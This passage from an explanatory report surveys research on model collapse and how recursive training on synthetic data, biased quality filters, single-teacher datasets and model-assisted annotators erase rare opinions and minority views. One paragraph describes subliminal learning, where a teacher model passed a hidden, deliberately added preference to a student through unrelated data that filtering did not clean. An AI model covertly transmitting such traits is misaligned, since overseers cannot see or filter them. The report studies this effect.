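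Bigger samples make chance losses rare. With 1,000 opinions per round, the first draw would miss the objection about once in 600 million attempts. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, for simple distributions, the time a chain of models takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus.

The second cause of collapse is that the generator favours typical answers, and more data doesn't remove it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common ways of choosing tokens favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model would produce too much typical text. Suppose the model can express the objection in one token and the developer samples at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling. The objection's share falls from 2% to about 0.4%, and about two in three samples of 100 answers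 won't include it. If the next model learns the reduced share and the developer keeps the same setting, the share falls to 0.04%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) warns that sampling rules which cut off unlikely tokens also remove rare content.

### The first prominent experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the first prominent experiment on model collapse in language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For every block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. They continued to a ninth generation and ran the experiment five times.

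They measured perplexity on the original articles, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. When later generations saw none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as long.

Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Across the experiment, later models wrote more text that the first model gave a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. If the same happened with opinions, the number of different views could stay high while coverage of real views fell, because errors would replace rare views that people hold.

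The experiment doesn't separate the two causes of collapse. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours typical text. They also penalised repeated phrases to make the model vary its wording, in case repetition explained the decline, but perplexity then doubled and the lost content did not come back.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing human data

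In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most such studies discard the old data after each round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. After each round they generated a new set of stories as large as the original, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

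The error in predicting unseen stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a fully synthetic set as large as the accumulated one.

A simpler case, in which each model fits a line to noisy points from the previous model, shows why. If new points replace the old ones, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If new points are added to the old ones instead, those from round *i* make up 1/*i* of the data, and the error they add is proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

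Rare content can still disappear when the average error is bounded. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The language experiment also provides little evidence about human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories.

Accumulation can also dilute a view without removing it. Suppose two of 100 human opinions contain the objection about colleagues, and a developer adds 900 generated opinions that all lack it. Coverage is unchanged, but the objection's share falls from 2% to 0.2%. If the developer then trains on a random 100 of the 1,000 opinions, there is an 81% chance the objection is missing. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much synthetic data a developer can mix with real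 data before collapse becomes unavoidable. In the paper's statistical model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse.

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study of image models, the error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called the increase collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the levelling off showed that accumulating data avoids collapse.

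The position paper shares two authors with the Gerstgrasser study and reaches a similar conclusion, that a catastrophic decline is unlikely as long as the training data still includes real data. It also estimates how long total collapse would take in the copying process described above, where the expected number of rounds until one option remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

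That is less reassuring for opinions, since a dataset may contain only 20 or 100 answers to a question. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues themselves expect rare content to disappear, though at an unknown rate. They knew of no work linking the choice between replacing and accumulating data to anything except average error, so the main argument against collapse doesn't settle whether rare views survive.

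### Minority groups

Rare content often concerns small groups of people. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tracked what happens over many generations when models' outputs enter later training data. It found that performance, fairness and the representation of minority groups can all decline, even if the original dataset was unbiased.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested this with a small language model and 27,752 professional biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. After training on these human-written biographies, the model went through five rounds of writing new ones and training on them. In one version of the experiment it continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

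The gender gap in the table reflects how much more often the model identifies the right profession for one gender than for the other, so lower is better. MMLU is a general multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%:

| Round | Continuations: gender gap | Continuations: MMLU | Whole texts: gender gap | Whole texts: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
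| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round of continuations supports this, since the gap widened while the MMLU score hardly moved, but in later rounds general ability clearly fell too. Perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement mainly shows that synthetic biographies are easy to predict.

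With whole texts, the gap between groups had almost returned to its starting point by round five. But by then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU and had become worse at identifying professions. The narrower gap is therefore not a sign of recovery, since a gap can also close when a model performs similarly badly for every group.

### Filters that reject rare views

Developers often check generated data before training on it, and this can prevent collapse on tasks with right answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix and that a program can check. When the model generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was correct for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it ranked highest was correct for only 19.2%. The output therefore contained plenty of good training data,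 but finding it required a check from outside the model.

The help doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues analyse a task with two possible labels, where a filter keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a model trained on what remains learns the correct rule as long as the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

A filter that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones would work even if almost 75% of the generated labels were wrong.

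The same filter could eliminate a minority opinion. Suppose that 80% of people hold one view and 20% another, and a quality filter keeps 90% of the responses expressing the common view but only 30% of the others, because they seem odd. The filtered data is split 92% to 8%. If a model learns this split and the developer filters its output again, the split becomes 97% to 3%, and after a third round it is 99% to 1%. It is right to filter out wrong sums this way, but not a view held by a fifth of the population.

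Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear regression, repeatedly using an imperfect filter helps at first by removing noise. In the long run, though, the model converges on the filter's estimate of the truth, including any bias in it, and it converges faster when the filter is stricter.

They also tested filtering on pictures of handwritten digits. A model trained on only 500 real images generated new ones, a second model scored their realism, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, the pictures were nearly as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images, whereas retraining without the filter made them much worse. They filtered each digit separately because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the selection, but the filter still rejected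 too many of the varieties that were harder to generate.

A developer could similarly filter opinions within each stance and type of reason, so that an unusual objection is compared only with similar ones. This would protect only views in categories that someone had thought to list.

Yi and colleagues got good results on news summaries too, but their filter compared each generated summary with one that a person had written. Contested questions have no such reference answer, and a stronger model's judgment is not a reliable substitute. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, using Llama 3 to select among summaries written by Llama 2 led to worse results than using Llama 2 itself.

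Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that a biased filter can also undo the protection provided by accumulating data. They consider a hospital or bank that checks synthetic data against its own records, which cover only part of the population. They prove that, for normally distributed data, variety shrinks towards zero if each round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, even though all the earlier samples stay in the pool. The same mathematics applies to selecting the answers a judge prefers.

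In their experiments, an image generator produced four times as many pictures as needed, and a filter kept a quarter of them. The researchers had divided the real images among ten parties so that each party saw an unrepresentative part. The table shows recall after ten rounds, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
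|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the average of the local images | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Best match to the spread of the local images | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Reference combined from all ten parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, filtering by similarity to the local average covered much less variety than random selection. On the other two datasets, both local filters did better than random selection, so a narrow reference does not always narrow the result. The combined reference, an approximation that the parties calculate together without sharing their images, worked best every time.

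The test was severe in one respect, because the original training images never entered the accumulating pool. It also used only images, so the size of the effect on written opinions is unknown. But Qiao and colleagues' explanation, that a filter with a narrow reference can wrongly reject rare, valid examples, also applies to opinions. A judge told to prefer the answer most people would choose, like the judge in Banerjee and colleagues' cost comparison, has such a reference.

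### Evidence about deployed models

Most of the language experiments above used models with fewer than a billion parameters, in loops that the researchers controlled. The idea that deployed models are losing content in the same way is an inference from these experiments and from the growing amount of generated text online.

Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, cite an estimate that 74.2% of new web pages contain some AI-generated material. They also found that English Wikipedia articles became steadily more alike from 2013 to 2025, but the increase began before the public had access to chatbots. They suggest that earlier translation software may have contributed, but they did not test this, and the number of articles also varied between years. Their forecast of when collapse might occur is therefore based on a trend whose cause is unknown.

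Qiu and colleagues found that recent models also tend to repeat themselves more than older ones, but preference tuning could have caused this without any training on other models' text. Showing that a deployed model had collapsed would require knowing what share of its training data was synthetic, which few outsiders know.

### Many datasets from one teacher

Generated data can narrow what models learn even without repeated retraining. Suppose ten developers each collect 100 opinions from the public. The chance that all ten miss the objection about colleagues, which 2% of people raise, is again about one in 600 million. If they each collect 100 answers from the same model instead, and it gives this objection once in 10,000 answers, the chance that all ten miss it is 90%. Combining the datasets would probably not bring the objection back, even if they used different prompts and appeared independent.

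Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Olmo gives some evidence that a model loses more variety when it learns from fewer sources, although preference tuning later erased most of the difference.

A teacher model can also pass on preferences that nobody can see in the data. Xie and Hu describe experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning. A model that had been made to prefer owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on this data came to prefer owls too. Filtering the data didn't prevent this. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, which is another reason to avoid relying on one family of models. Researchers deliberately added the traits in these experiments, so the results don't show how often ordinary opinions spread this way.

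*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and proves that a model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on another model's output, as long as that output traces back to stable sources. But a stable teacher can still omit the same objection every time, and its students won't learn that objection from it. Using different models can help, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) indicates, but only to the extent that they omit different things.

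### Annotators who use models

The usual protection against collapse is to add human data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an early analysis, found that a larger share of human annotation makes repeated retraining more stable. This protection fails if the people supplying the data get their answers from a model.

Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and a classifier that detects generated text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Such classifiers make mistakes, and the study was small, covered one writing task and took place soon after the release of ChatGPT. Workers are probably also less tempted to use a model when choosing a label than when writing a summary. In the more recent pilot described earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that models had written most of the crowdworkers'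 answers, though this was not a measured rate.

People who use a model may each do better work while their ideas become more alike. Satharasi and Iyengar cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, in which people who used generative AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than those who worked alone (effect size 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (−0.86). *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that models can change a community's language in this way without retraining, because people choose, repeat and publish what models write.

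The effect on a soft label can be large. Suppose that 20% of people find a comment offensive, and that 40% of the annotators, regardless of their own views, copy the answer of a model that always calls it harmless. Only the other 60% report what they think, so the share of "offensive" labels falls to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. A developer who treated these labels as human judgments would underestimate the share of people who find the comment offensive by two fifths, and collecting more labels in the same way would not correct the error.
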